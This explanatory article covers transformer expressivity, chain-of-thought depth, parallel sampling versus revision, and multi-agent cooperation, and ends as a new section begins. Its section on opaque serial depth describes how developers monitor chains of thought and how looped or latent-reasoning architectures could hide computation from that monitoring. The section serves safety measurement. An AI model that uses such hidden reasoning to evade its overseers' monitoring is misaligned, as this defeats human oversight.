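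A constant-depth circuit with majority gates can count, which lets it add a long list of numbers, multiply, and compute the weighted averages that attention needs. A fixed number of layers of gates can therefore simulate each transformer layer, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers, run once, can solve only problems in TC⁰.

The proof needs an assumption about precision, since a number with unlimited digits could hold the entire input and hide a great deal of computation. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the limit for numbers whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites their result in terms of first-order logic with majority quantifiers. If the number of bits is fixed, as in real models, the limit is tighter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial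 Problems*, place such transformers in AC⁰, which has no majority gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, finds that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC⁰.

### Five cups and a million swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and somebody swaps two of them at a time, a million times. Following the cups one swap at a time takes a million steps. But processors can combine swaps in parallel, before the cups' positions are known. Take four swaps: places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 3 and 4. One processor combines the first two and finds that they turn ABCDE into BCADE. Another combines the last two and finds that they move the cup in place 5 to place 3, the cup in 3 to 4, and the cup in 4 to 5. Applied to BCADE, this gives BCEAD, the same row as making the four swaps separately.

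There are only 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so a combined result takes no more space to store than a single rearrangement. Processors can then combine pairs of pairs, and twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps.

Twenty rounds is a small number, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the series, and a billion swaps take thirty. With two cups, a constant-depth circuit is enough, because the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and majority gates can count them. The problem with three or four cups also reduces to a fixed number of such counts. Rearrangements of five cups do not reduce in this way (in algebra, the group S₅ is "not solvable"), and nobody has found a constant-depth circuit of feasible size for them. A circuit could look up the answer in a table, but the table would need 120ⁿ entries to cover every series of n rearrangements.

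Li and colleagues say the problem is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. This conjecture is equivalent to TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Liu and colleagues use the same example and write as if the conjecture were settled, but their conclusion that a single pass cannot track five cups also depends on it.

Even if the conjecture is true, a particular model may still succeed. Its input length is limited, and the logarithm of that length may be smaller than its number of layers. If one round of combining took four layers, 96 layers would allow 24 rounds, enough for more than 16 million swaps. A real model that loses track of the cups after a few dozen swaps has probably not learned to combine swaps this way, though it may have enough layers to do so. For P-complete problems, such as evaluating a circuit, the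 gap between the depth needed and the layers available is much wider, because nobody knows a method whose depth grows as slowly as a logarithm.

### What a chain of thought adds

A transformer can carry out more dependent steps than its layers allow in a single pass by writing tokens. The last layer determines the next token, which becomes input to the first layer in the next pass. Later passes can also use the lists of numbers that the model computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can use only those produced by lower layers, so the written token is the only way to return a result from a higher layer to a lower one. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, but it adds a full pass through the layers to the longest chain of dependent steps.

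In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after every swap. Each pass then needs only the latest order and the next swap, so a few layers are enough however many swaps there are.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the input has n tokens, a chain of about log n tokens (about 20 when n is a million) adds little, because the model still can't solve any problem that needs more than a logarithmic amount of memory. If the usual conjectures hold, this rules out even simple-sounding tasks like deciding whether a network of one-way roads contains a route from one town to another. A chain proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves to a new state with each symbol it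 reads. The five cups are an automaton with 120 states. With a polynomial number of tokens, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including the P-complete ones. The results for linear and polynomial chains assume that the transformer rescales its numbers between layers slightly differently from ordinary transformers.

Li and colleagues proved a related theorem for models with fixed precision. A transformer that writes a chain of T tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, provided that the transformer's lists of numbers lengthen with the logarithm of the input length. In each pass, the model looks up the values it has already written for the next gate's inputs, applies the gate, and writes the output as one token. Because the circuit's wiring is built into the model, each input length may need its own model, and the class of problems these models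 can solve, called P/poly, is somewhat larger than P.

In this construction, the chain's length equals the circuit's work W, even when its depth D is small. A circuit with a million gates in twenty layers takes a million tokens, although a parallel computer could evaluate it in about twenty rounds. Writing out reasoning makes deep computations possible, but it also turns many shallow ones into long chains. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* cites research on the smallest number of tokens that various natural problems require.

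These theorems are about what a model could do with some choice of weights. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights, or that the model will carry out each step correctly. If a model gets each step right with 99.99% probability and never notices its mistakes, it completes a chain of 10,000 steps without error only about 37% of the time.

### Filler tokens, loops and recurrent layers

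Extra tokens add depth only if the model chooses them. If a model has to print a thousand dots before its answer, every dot is known in advance, so processors can handle them all in the same pass, and no result from the last layer feeds back into the first. The dots can still serve as scratch space. For instance, a model could check whether any two numbers in a list add up to zero by testing a different pair at each dot. Such filler tokens add width, and as long as their number is polynomial in the input length, the model is still a fixed-depth transformer with a longer input, so it stays within TC⁰.

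Looped transformers add depth by sending their lists of numbers through the same layers several times before writing a token. Ten loops through 12 layers are as deep as 120 separate layers, with a tenth of the weights. A loop can also achieve more than a step in a chain of thought, because it revises the lists at every position, while the step adds only one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations. With a logarithmic number of iterations, they can do strictly more.

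In the one-way roads example, a looped model with enough scratch space can use a form of pointer doubling, so twenty loops cover routes of up to a million roads. Twenty written tokens couldn't do the same, because they carry far too little information.

Recurrent neural networks add a step of depth with every token they read. They can store the table of how rearrangements of the cups combine and apply it once per swap. Engineers have tried to keep this ability while training in parallel. The best-known result is Mamba, a type of state-space model. Its running summary changes from token to token by a linear rule, and processors can combine linear steps in advance, much as repeated squaring gives a high power of a matrix. According to Liu and colleagues, this shortcut also removes the extra depth, and the main types of state-space model cannot track the five cups in one pass either.

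### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues generalize from these results to the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which is that progress on many important machine learning tasks, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential steps and not just more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial if it is not. By this definition, tracking the cups is a parallel problem, even though it seems too much for a single pass of fixed depth.

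The table gives their classification of common methods. A multilayer perceptron is a plain layered network without attention.

| Method | Runs in parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, one pass | Yes | No |
| Transformer, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba, one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent neural network | No | Yes |
| Repeated layers | No | Yes |
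| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
| Diffusion model built on a constant-depth network | No method known | No |

Liu and colleagues' evidence that inherently serial problems matter outside theory is uneven, and it is strongest for simulation. Rule 110, a row of cells that evolves under eight simple rules, can run any computer program, and predicting it is P-complete. Colliding billiard balls can also act as a computer, so simulating moving bodies exactly is in general just as hard to do in fewer sequential steps. For decision making, Liu and colleagues construct problems in which finding even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial. They also cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid, where a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096.

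The argument about mathematical questions is weaker. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem can be drawn as a graph of arithmetic operations, so solving it resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete. But Valiant, Skyum and colleagues proved that arithmetic circuits of moderate degree have shallow equivalents, and a word problem about cans of soda requires multiplying only a few quantities together. Experiments that compare long chains of thought with many short ones are better evidence for this part of the hypothesis than the resemblance is.

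The last row of the table comes from a new theorem about diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image, video or text remains. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, then any problem the model solves with high probability is also in TC⁰, even if the model takes infinitely many steps, each starting from the result of the one before.

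The proof starts from an earlier result on how fast diffusion converges. Apart from network errors and a logarithmic factor, the distance between the model's output and the ideal distribution shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d measures how many independent directions the output can vary in. If d does not grow with the problem, a fixed number of steps brings the model close enough to give the right answer more than half the time. Because each step is a constant-depth pass, the whole computation also has constant depth. Running many copies in parallel and taking a majority vote can remove the remaining randomness, and this adds only one layer of gates.

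Experimental results fit the theorem fairly well. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which image generation stopped improving at about 300 steps, and a language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the theorem holds only if d stays fixed and the network has learned its task well. The limit may not apply to a diffusion model that writes out a long piece of reasoning, because its output grows with the problem. A network trained for something other than removing noise could, in principle, use the same steps to run any program.

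Liu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They call one-pass models "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems, but whether P contains any such problems depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NC. The theory also concerns the worst case, so a parallel method might solve most of the instances that people care about, or give a good enough approximation. For problems outside P, the amount of work is usually a greater obstacle than depth, as with the lock with 100 switches. They also found no way to extend the theory from trained models to the training process.

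### Measuring the depth of real models

The theorems treat the number of layers as a constant but don't specify its size. In 2026 two groups of researchers quantified it for safety reasons. Developers read a model's chain of thought to check that it isn't planning anything harmful, and this works best if the model can't do much sequential reasoning between written tokens.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path through a computation that does not pass through anything a person can interpret. For an ordinary transformer, every token counts as interpretable, so the path covers one pass through the model. To avoid arguments about what counts as a layer, the paper breaks the pass into elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, such as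 by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. A unit with four inputs has depth 4, because multiplying the inputs by their weights takes one round, adding the products in pairs takes two, and applying the output function takes one.

The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, excluding circuits so large that they could contain a table of all the answers. Since finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on its depth from circuits they could construct. The table shows these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

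| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The logarithm appears because these operations, unlike majority gates, take only two inputs at a time, so attention has to sum over the text through a tree. For the 1B model with a text of 32,768 tokens, the logarithm accounts for only 120 of the 4,490 operations.

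Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, but its results are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, with 11 billion active weights. It calculated 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The first figure is for a text of only 512 tokens, but this hardly affects the comparison, since by the hand-derived formula a text that short would lower Gemma's depth by only 128.

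*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research, uses a more specific test of what counts as interpretable. The tokens must have got their meanings from training on human language or other media that people understand, and later training must not have turned them into a code for something else. Garbled reasoning still passes this test, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

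They also let one operation compute any function of two 32-bit values, which folds several of the earlier operations into one. By these rules Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of the earlier figure for the same model. Numbers from the two papers are therefore not comparable. For a standard transformer with L layers, lists of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

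depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, lists of 16,384 numbers and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the length of the text would add 100, and doubling the number of layers would add 9,300.

Sheffield and colleagues found no model with published weights that uses a chain of thought and is deeper than 17,000 operations, and they would be surprised if any secret model exceeded twice that. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training budgets continue to grow fivefold each year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Companies have obtained far more sequential computation by letting models write longer. By the same count, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens gives even the small Gemma 3 1B a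 path of up to about 20 million operations, but that path passes through readable text at least once every 1,954 operations.

A high opaque depth does not always mean more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has an unusually high figure because each of its 61 layers twice runs a rescaling procedure with a depth of 100. This adds 12,200 operations to the path, but each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. The measure may also overstate reasoning in diffusion models. Sheffield and colleagues count every step of Google's DiffusionGemma towards its opaque depth, because hidden numbers pass from one step to the next. If the theorem of Liu and colleagues applied to such a model, most of those steps would add nothing beyond what a fixed number of steps could provide.

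Much larger increases in opaque depth are possible. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the model's final list of numbers back into the first layer without turning it into a token. A thousand such steps make the opaque depth a thousand times that of a single pass. Looping multiplies depth by the number of loops, which could be two or more. A group of agents that exchange messages in ordinary text has no greater opaque depth than one agent, however many there are.

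Looping drew public attention in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used "recurrent depth". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) said that part of such a model's reasoning would not appear in natural language. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, objected that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a written chain of thought. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and so would making the model larger.

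OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). This rules out hidden chains thousands of times longer than before, but it doesn't rule out a noticeable increase. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

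Tests without a chain of thought do show an improvement. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 such benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Greater depth could explain the gain, but so could a wider or better-trained network with the same number of dependent steps.

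## Can many short attempts replace one long chain of reasoning?

A longer chain of thought lets a language model carry out more dependent steps, but the model has to write them one after another. Parallel sampling uses spare hardware to run the model many times at once, independently, on the same problem, and some rule then chooses or combines the answers. This works well when a single attempt has a fair chance of success and there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. If every attempt is too short to reach the answer, a thousand of them may be little better than guesses.

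### Producing an answer and recognising it

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, and 460 have a 99% chance. If an attempt takes an hour, a single copy that keeps trying needs 100 hours on average, while 460 copies running in parallel will almost certainly find a correct answer within an hour. Adding copies saves the time spent on repeated attempts, but doesn't shorten the hour that a successful attempt takes.

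The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/p. If p is one in a million, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 4.6 million attempts, and if p is zero, no number is enough. The formula applies to only one problem at a time. A model that always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest has an average p of 0.5, but extra attempts don't help it solve any more of them. Researchers therefore measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct.

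Coverage doesn't measure whether we can identify the correct attempt. One way to choose an answer is majority voting, which picks the most common one. If a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time, a vote over 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. But voting can fail when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of attempts and its most common wrong answer in 30%, then 20 attempts will include the right answer about 99% of the time, but adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

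Best-of-n scores each attempt with a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model, and returns the attempt with the highest score. With a perfect verifier, it solves every problem for which at least one attempt is correct. A slightly unreliable verifier can fail badly when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in 10,000 is right and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the others, then 10,000 attempts yield about one correct answer and 100 incorrect ones that pass. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a public set of human labels to train a model to score each step of a mathematical solution, and found that even plain best-of-n was prone to selecting wrong answers that the model had scored too highly.

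The choice of rule also affects how long the user waits. A vote cannot finish until the slowest attempt it counts is done, whereas a reliable verifier can end the search as soon as one attempt produces a correct answer.

### One hundred steps at 90% accuracy

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step is right with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the result. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 37,650 attempts. Reaching a 90% chance of at least one perfect attempt requires about 86,700 attempts, or 8.7 million steps in total.

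Suppose that a perfect verifier can check each step. Three copies try the first step at once, the verifier picks out a correct result, and three copies use it to try the second step. All three fail at a step with probability 0.001, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. This takes 300 tries, roughly 29,000 times fewer than before, which greatly reduces the work W. The serial depth D is unchanged. The task still takes 100 rounds, because no copy can start a step before the previous one is finished.

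A more accurate model helps at least as much. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step is right with probability p, the longest task a model completes with probability s has about ln s / ln p steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is six steps at 90% accuracy per step, 68 at 99% and 692 at 99.9%. A model with 99% accuracy completes the 100-step task in 37% of attempts, so five attempts give it about the same chance of at least one success as 86,700 attempts give the weaker model.

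The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them, but neither assumption is quite true. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers and found that models answering without written reasoning then made more mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect.

### The graph task in *Let Me Think!*

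In the 100-step example, every attempt is long enough to finish. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies attempts that may be too short. A model receives a list of links between numbered nodes, in random order. The links form two separate networks of the same shape. The model must pick which of two target nodes is in the same network as a given starting node, so a random guess is right half the time.

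The paper's first theorem compares one long chain of thought with many very short ones. A single chain whose length is polynomial in the number of nodes can solve every case, because the model can write out a search that spreads from the starting node. But if each chain has a fixed length, say ten tokens, however large the network is, a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains does hardly better than a coin toss on some networks. The vote adds one more gate to a fixed number of passes through the transformer, so the whole procedure stays within TC⁰. The theorem depends on the unproved conjecture that constant-depth circuits can't solve every problem that needs only a logarithmic amount of memory.

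The other two theorems cover longer chains but use a simplified model of reasoning. In this model, an algorithm can learn about the network only by looking up a node's neighbours, and the number of lookups is at most proportional to the length of the chain of thought. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification has no direct theoretical backing, although their experiments support it.

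In the second theorem, each network is a single path of L nodes, and the starting node is at one end. An algorithm that walks along the path finds the answer with L − 1 questions, or 99 for a path of 100 nodes. An algorithm that asks at most (L − 2)/2 questions (49 for that path) is right exactly half the time. With so few questions, there is always a stretch that the algorithm has not examined on either path. Swapping the far ends of the two paths there would not change anything it has seen.

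The third theorem shows that attempts can fail even when they are long enough to reach the target if they take no wrong turns. The network is now a row of d junctions. A short route of l links and a long route of 2l links connect each junction to the next, so the shortest way to the target has ld links. The algorithm can query only nodes it has already seen, and it can't tell the two routes apart until it has gone l steps along one of them. With somewhat more than 2ld queries, it almost always succeeds. With somewhat fewer than 1.5ld, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows.

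With 400 junctions and short routes of ten links, the shortest way has 4,000 links. According to the theorem, some algorithm succeeds at least 99.9% of the time with 9,600 questions. With 4,800 questions, no algorithm reaches the target more than about six times in a million, so it would take at least 160,000 such attempts to expect one success. A majority vote would need over a billion attempts to be right two-thirds of the time, because nearly every vote is a guess.

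Mirtaheri and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on networks of this kind with added dead ends. Some models learned from examples that listed only the shortest path. Others learned from longer paths, or from a full record of a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. All received the same amount of training text. On networks with five junctions (depth 5), the model trained on searches always produced a valid chain of links to the correct target. The model trained on longer paths did so in 11.16% of cases, and the one trained on shortest paths in 0.0%.

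The shortest-path model could not tell in advance which route was the short one. Its success rate matched that of turning at random, which is 1 in (3 × 4^(d − 1)) at depth d, or 1 in 768 at depth 5. Extra attempts raised its accuracy as the coverage formula predicts. At that rate, by calculation, 95% accuracy takes about 110 attempts at depth 3, 1,770 at depth 5 and 1.8 million at depth 10, if the model guesses whenever no attempt succeeds. The researchers also cut off the search-trained model's chains at various lengths. For any total number of tokens, one longer chain did better than several shorter ones.

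They repeated the test with three existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and s1 families. These models needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Voting over up to 64 chains helped only beyond that point. This test used only 32 numberings of a single network.

Training can also lengthen the chains. The researchers took a model trained on paths in networks of depth 3 and trained it further on its own answers that passed the check. After four rounds, its rate of valid answers had risen from 21.16% to 92.02%. Its chains had also grown longer and included backtracking, which its original examples did not contain.

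All of these results limit only independent attempts, not parallel computation in general. Connectivity in such networks is in NC, the class of problems that cooperating processors can solve very quickly. For example, 1,000 threads can start at random nodes on two paths of 10,000 nodes each. Each thread walks in both directions until it meets another thread's starting node or the end of a path, which usually takes a few dozen steps and hardly ever more than a few hundred. The threads then report which starting nodes they met, and pointer doubling joins the reports in about ten rounds. One walker would need 9,999 steps. A vote among the threads would be useless because no thread has enough information to determine the answer on its own, but their combined reports do.

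### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues found a similar advantage for written reasoning in a task that requires no search. They gave models a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Without written reasoning, even the best model they tested on one word per turn, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

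Sinha and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 12B give several direct answers in each turn and took a majority vote. Together, the answers used as many tokens as an average chain of thought. With one word per turn, voting helped only slightly. With two words per turn, it did not match the chain of thought. Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one fairly small model. Voting probably fell short because it removes only scattered mistakes, so it fails when the most common direct answer is wrong.

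They also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, handled at most six. Among models that used written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in principle learn to add the whole list in one pass, so these figures don't show that addition needs a long chain. They therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices. Theorists believe no constant-depth method can multiply lists of these matrices of every length. Without written reasoning, none of the models could multiply even two matrices. But multiplying two small matrices needs very little depth, so this failure also reflects what the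 models had learned more than any theoretical limit.

### When more attempts beat more thinking

Studies of competition mathematics have found the opposite. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on its output, and two other reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO. They sampled five solutions to each question and ranked them by length. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate, and they were sometimes less accurate on the hardest tests. When a model answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, the correct solutions were shorter on average.

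This does not prove that brevity causes success, because a model may write more when it has gone wrong and keeps trying to recover. To test the effect of length directly, Zeng and colleagues removed the final answer from finished solutions and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", which made the model continue. They did this up to 40 times per solution, on 90 questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. QwQ and the smallest R1 model became steadily less accurate. LIMO and the R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated.

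In every model, revision turned a wrong answer into a right one in fewer than 10% of cases. Of the small R1 models, the two larger ones repeated their original wrong answer at least 70% of the time. For the same number of tokens, generating up to ten fresh solutions gave much higher coverage than repeated revision. It also took less computation, because a model that extends a long text has to process all of it for each new token.

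Zeng and colleagues then included solution length in the vote. They divided the number of solutions that gave each answer by the logarithm of those solutions' average length, so short solutions counted slightly more. The table shows the percentage of AIME questions answered correctly.

| Model | Vote over 2 solutions | Vote over 16 | Vote over 16, favouring short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32b | 59.8 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
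| R1-Distill-14b | 58.9 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5b | 24.0 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| QwQ | 41.8 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| LIMO | 56.7 | 68.9 | 70.0 |

A majority vote over two solutions can't correct a mistake, so the first column is close to the accuracy of a single attempt. Using 16 attempts raised accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points. Favouring short solutions changed the result by at most 2.2 points, or about two questions, and made it slightly worse for two of the five models. These figures only weakly support Zeng and colleagues' description of the improvement as significant. Taking the shortest of the 16 solutions was far worse than voting.

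Other studies suggest the same. Zeng and colleagues cite three in which shortening such models' chains of reasoning did no harm, and another in which models reached a correct intermediate result and then departed from it.

### Why revision gets stuck

It is surprising that fresh attempts do so well, because a model that can read its earlier answers should be able to improve on them. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, September 2026) offers an explanation. The paper tests three methods that build on earlier answers. In the first, the model summarises its last answer and then answers again, seeing only the summary. In the second, it criticises its last answer and then revises it. The third, recursive self-aggregation, produces twelve answers at a time and bases each new answer on three random ones from the previous round.

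They ran these methods with OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B. The problems were 400 questions from mathematical olympiads, 39 harder competition questions known as AMO-Bench-P, and 100 puzzles based on games. A program grouped similar answers and looked for attractors, Rance and colleagues' term for groups that a run has less than a 10% chance of leaving at each step. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered one by their fourth round, and new correct answers became rare soon afterwards.

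An attractor does no harm if its answers are correct. On a question about the diagonals of a polygon with 1,001 sides, one run reached the right answer, 499,000, immediately and kept it. Another made a different error in each of its first three answers, then repeated the same false argument from the fourth onward. By comparing pairs of runs on the same question, Rance and colleagues estimated that escaping the bad attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

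They achieved part of this by picking one of the three models at random for every call. On average, the share of runs trapped by the fourth round was 21.2 percentage points lower than with GPT OSS 120B alone. Even a much weaker model can help. On one hand-picked question, GPT OSS kept returning 17,424, while Gemma often returned 132, which was even less sound but came from a different approach. When GPT OSS had to reconcile the two, it identified its error, changed its answer to 263 and then reached the correct answer, 69,169. Rewording the question or making the sampling more random did not clearly help.

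Attractors are more common on some tasks than others. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, between 8% and 26% of single-model runs had entered one by the fourth round.

### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "sequential". In the graph and running-total experiments, a longer chain lets the model carry out steps it has not yet done. In the experiments on revision, the model has already written a complete solution and uses the extra tokens to reconsider it. Rance and colleagues count a whole chain of thought as a single call to the model, however long it is. Their parallel baseline therefore consists of many long chains, and its success is not evidence that short chains would work as well. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy on the AIME dropped considerably when they limited solutions to fewer than about 16,000 tokens.

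| Study | One attempt | Sequential alternative | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | A short chain | One longer search | Vote, or a path that a program checks | Longer chain |
| Sinha and colleagues | A direct answer | A chain of thought | Vote | Chain of thought |
| Zeng and colleagues | A complete long chain | Up to 40 revisions | Coverage | Parallel attempts |
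| Rance and colleagues, one model | A complete answer | Up to 59 further rounds | Coverage | About equal |
| Rance and colleagues, three models | A complete answer | Up to 59 further rounds | Coverage | Further rounds, in most cases |

Whether short attempts are enough also depends on the task. A walk through a network takes a minimum number of steps, and an attempt that stops early gives almost no information about the answer. Solving an olympiad question often depends on finding the right idea, and the solution may then be fairly short. A new attempt can start from a different idea, while a revision of an earlier attempt tends to keep the same one.

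Coverage also favours methods that produce varied answers, because it counts a problem as solved if any answer is right, as though a perfect verifier were available. That assumption is reasonable for the graph task, where a program can check a path instantly, but less so for a mathematical question with no answer key. When Zeng and colleagues counted only each method's final answer, the results were closer. Revision improved the 32-billion-parameter R1 model up to about 10,000 tokens, whereas voting had no effect with fewer than three solutions.

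Snell and colleagues had seen part of this pattern in 2024. They used PaLM 2, an older Google model, and had to train it to revise its answers because ordinary models were bad at this. Revision worked better on easier school competition questions, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. On harder ones, fresh attempts or a search guided by a verifier tended to work better, and on the hardest, none of these methods helped much. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation needed to estimate each question's difficulty.

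### Attempts that share their results

Recursive self-aggregation combines both approaches, since each round runs in parallel and later rounds build on earlier ones. Rance and colleagues ran five rounds of twelve answers, which gave 60 attempts with only five model calls in sequence. The two methods with one answer per round also made 60 attempts, but they needed 119 calls in sequence because each answer after the first followed a summary or a critique. The table shows coverage in per cent, and some of the values for mixed models are sums of rounded figures.

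| Method | Calls in sequence | Models | Olympiad questions | AMO-Bench-P | Game puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 1 | GPT OSS 120B | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| Independent answers | 1 | Three, mixed | 82.0 | 62.8 | 77.3 |
| Summarise and answer again | 119 | GPT OSS 120B | 81.3 | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Summarise and answer again | 119 | Three, mixed | 84.3 | 64.9 | 79.3 |
| Criticise and revise | 119 | GPT OSS 120B | 84.3 | 62.4 | 80.7 |
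| Criticise and revise | 119 | Three, mixed | 86.3 | 65.0 | 77.3 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 5 | GPT OSS 120B | 80.0 | 66.7 | 79.0 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 5 | Three, mixed | 87.2 | 70.0 | 81.3 |

With GPT OSS alone, no method was clearly better than 60 independent answers, although two of the methods take about a hundred times as long. With mixed models, self-aggregation had the highest coverage on all three sets, and it would finish far sooner than the methods that revise one answer at a time.

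Rance and colleagues report that the mixed sequential methods cover 3.3 percentage points more than parallel sampling, but the parallel baseline in that comparison also gives two-thirds of its attempts to the weaker models. Against 60 attempts by GPT OSS alone, the average gain is about 1.9 points. AMO-Bench-P has only 39 questions, so each one accounts for 2.6 percentage points.

Higher coverage did not always produce better final answers. Constant switching between models also caused self-aggregation to discard correct answers, and its final accuracy fell below that of GPT OSS alone. Rance and colleagues then used the weaker models mostly in the early rounds and only GPT OSS at the end. This raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on the olympiad questions and 2.3 on the game puzzles, at a lower cost than using GPT OSS throughout.

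The experiments did not include the strongest commercial models because of the expense. Among larger open models, a mixture of GPT OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B kept solving new AMO-Bench-P questions after the single-model version had stopped. Another pairing, with Qwen 3.5 122B, had almost no room to improve on the 400 olympiad questions because the two baselines had already covered 389 and 395 of them. Mixing the models made the result slightly worse.

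## Do thousands of cooperating AI agents finish sooner?

Agents working independently each have to solve the whole problem, while cooperating agents can divide it, share what they find and avoid repeating work. This can help them finish sooner when parts of the problem don't depend on each other. But they also spend time writing and reading messages, and one of them has to combine the results. Researchers have published much more about how well teams of agents perform than about how long they take.

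### Teams on a fixed budget

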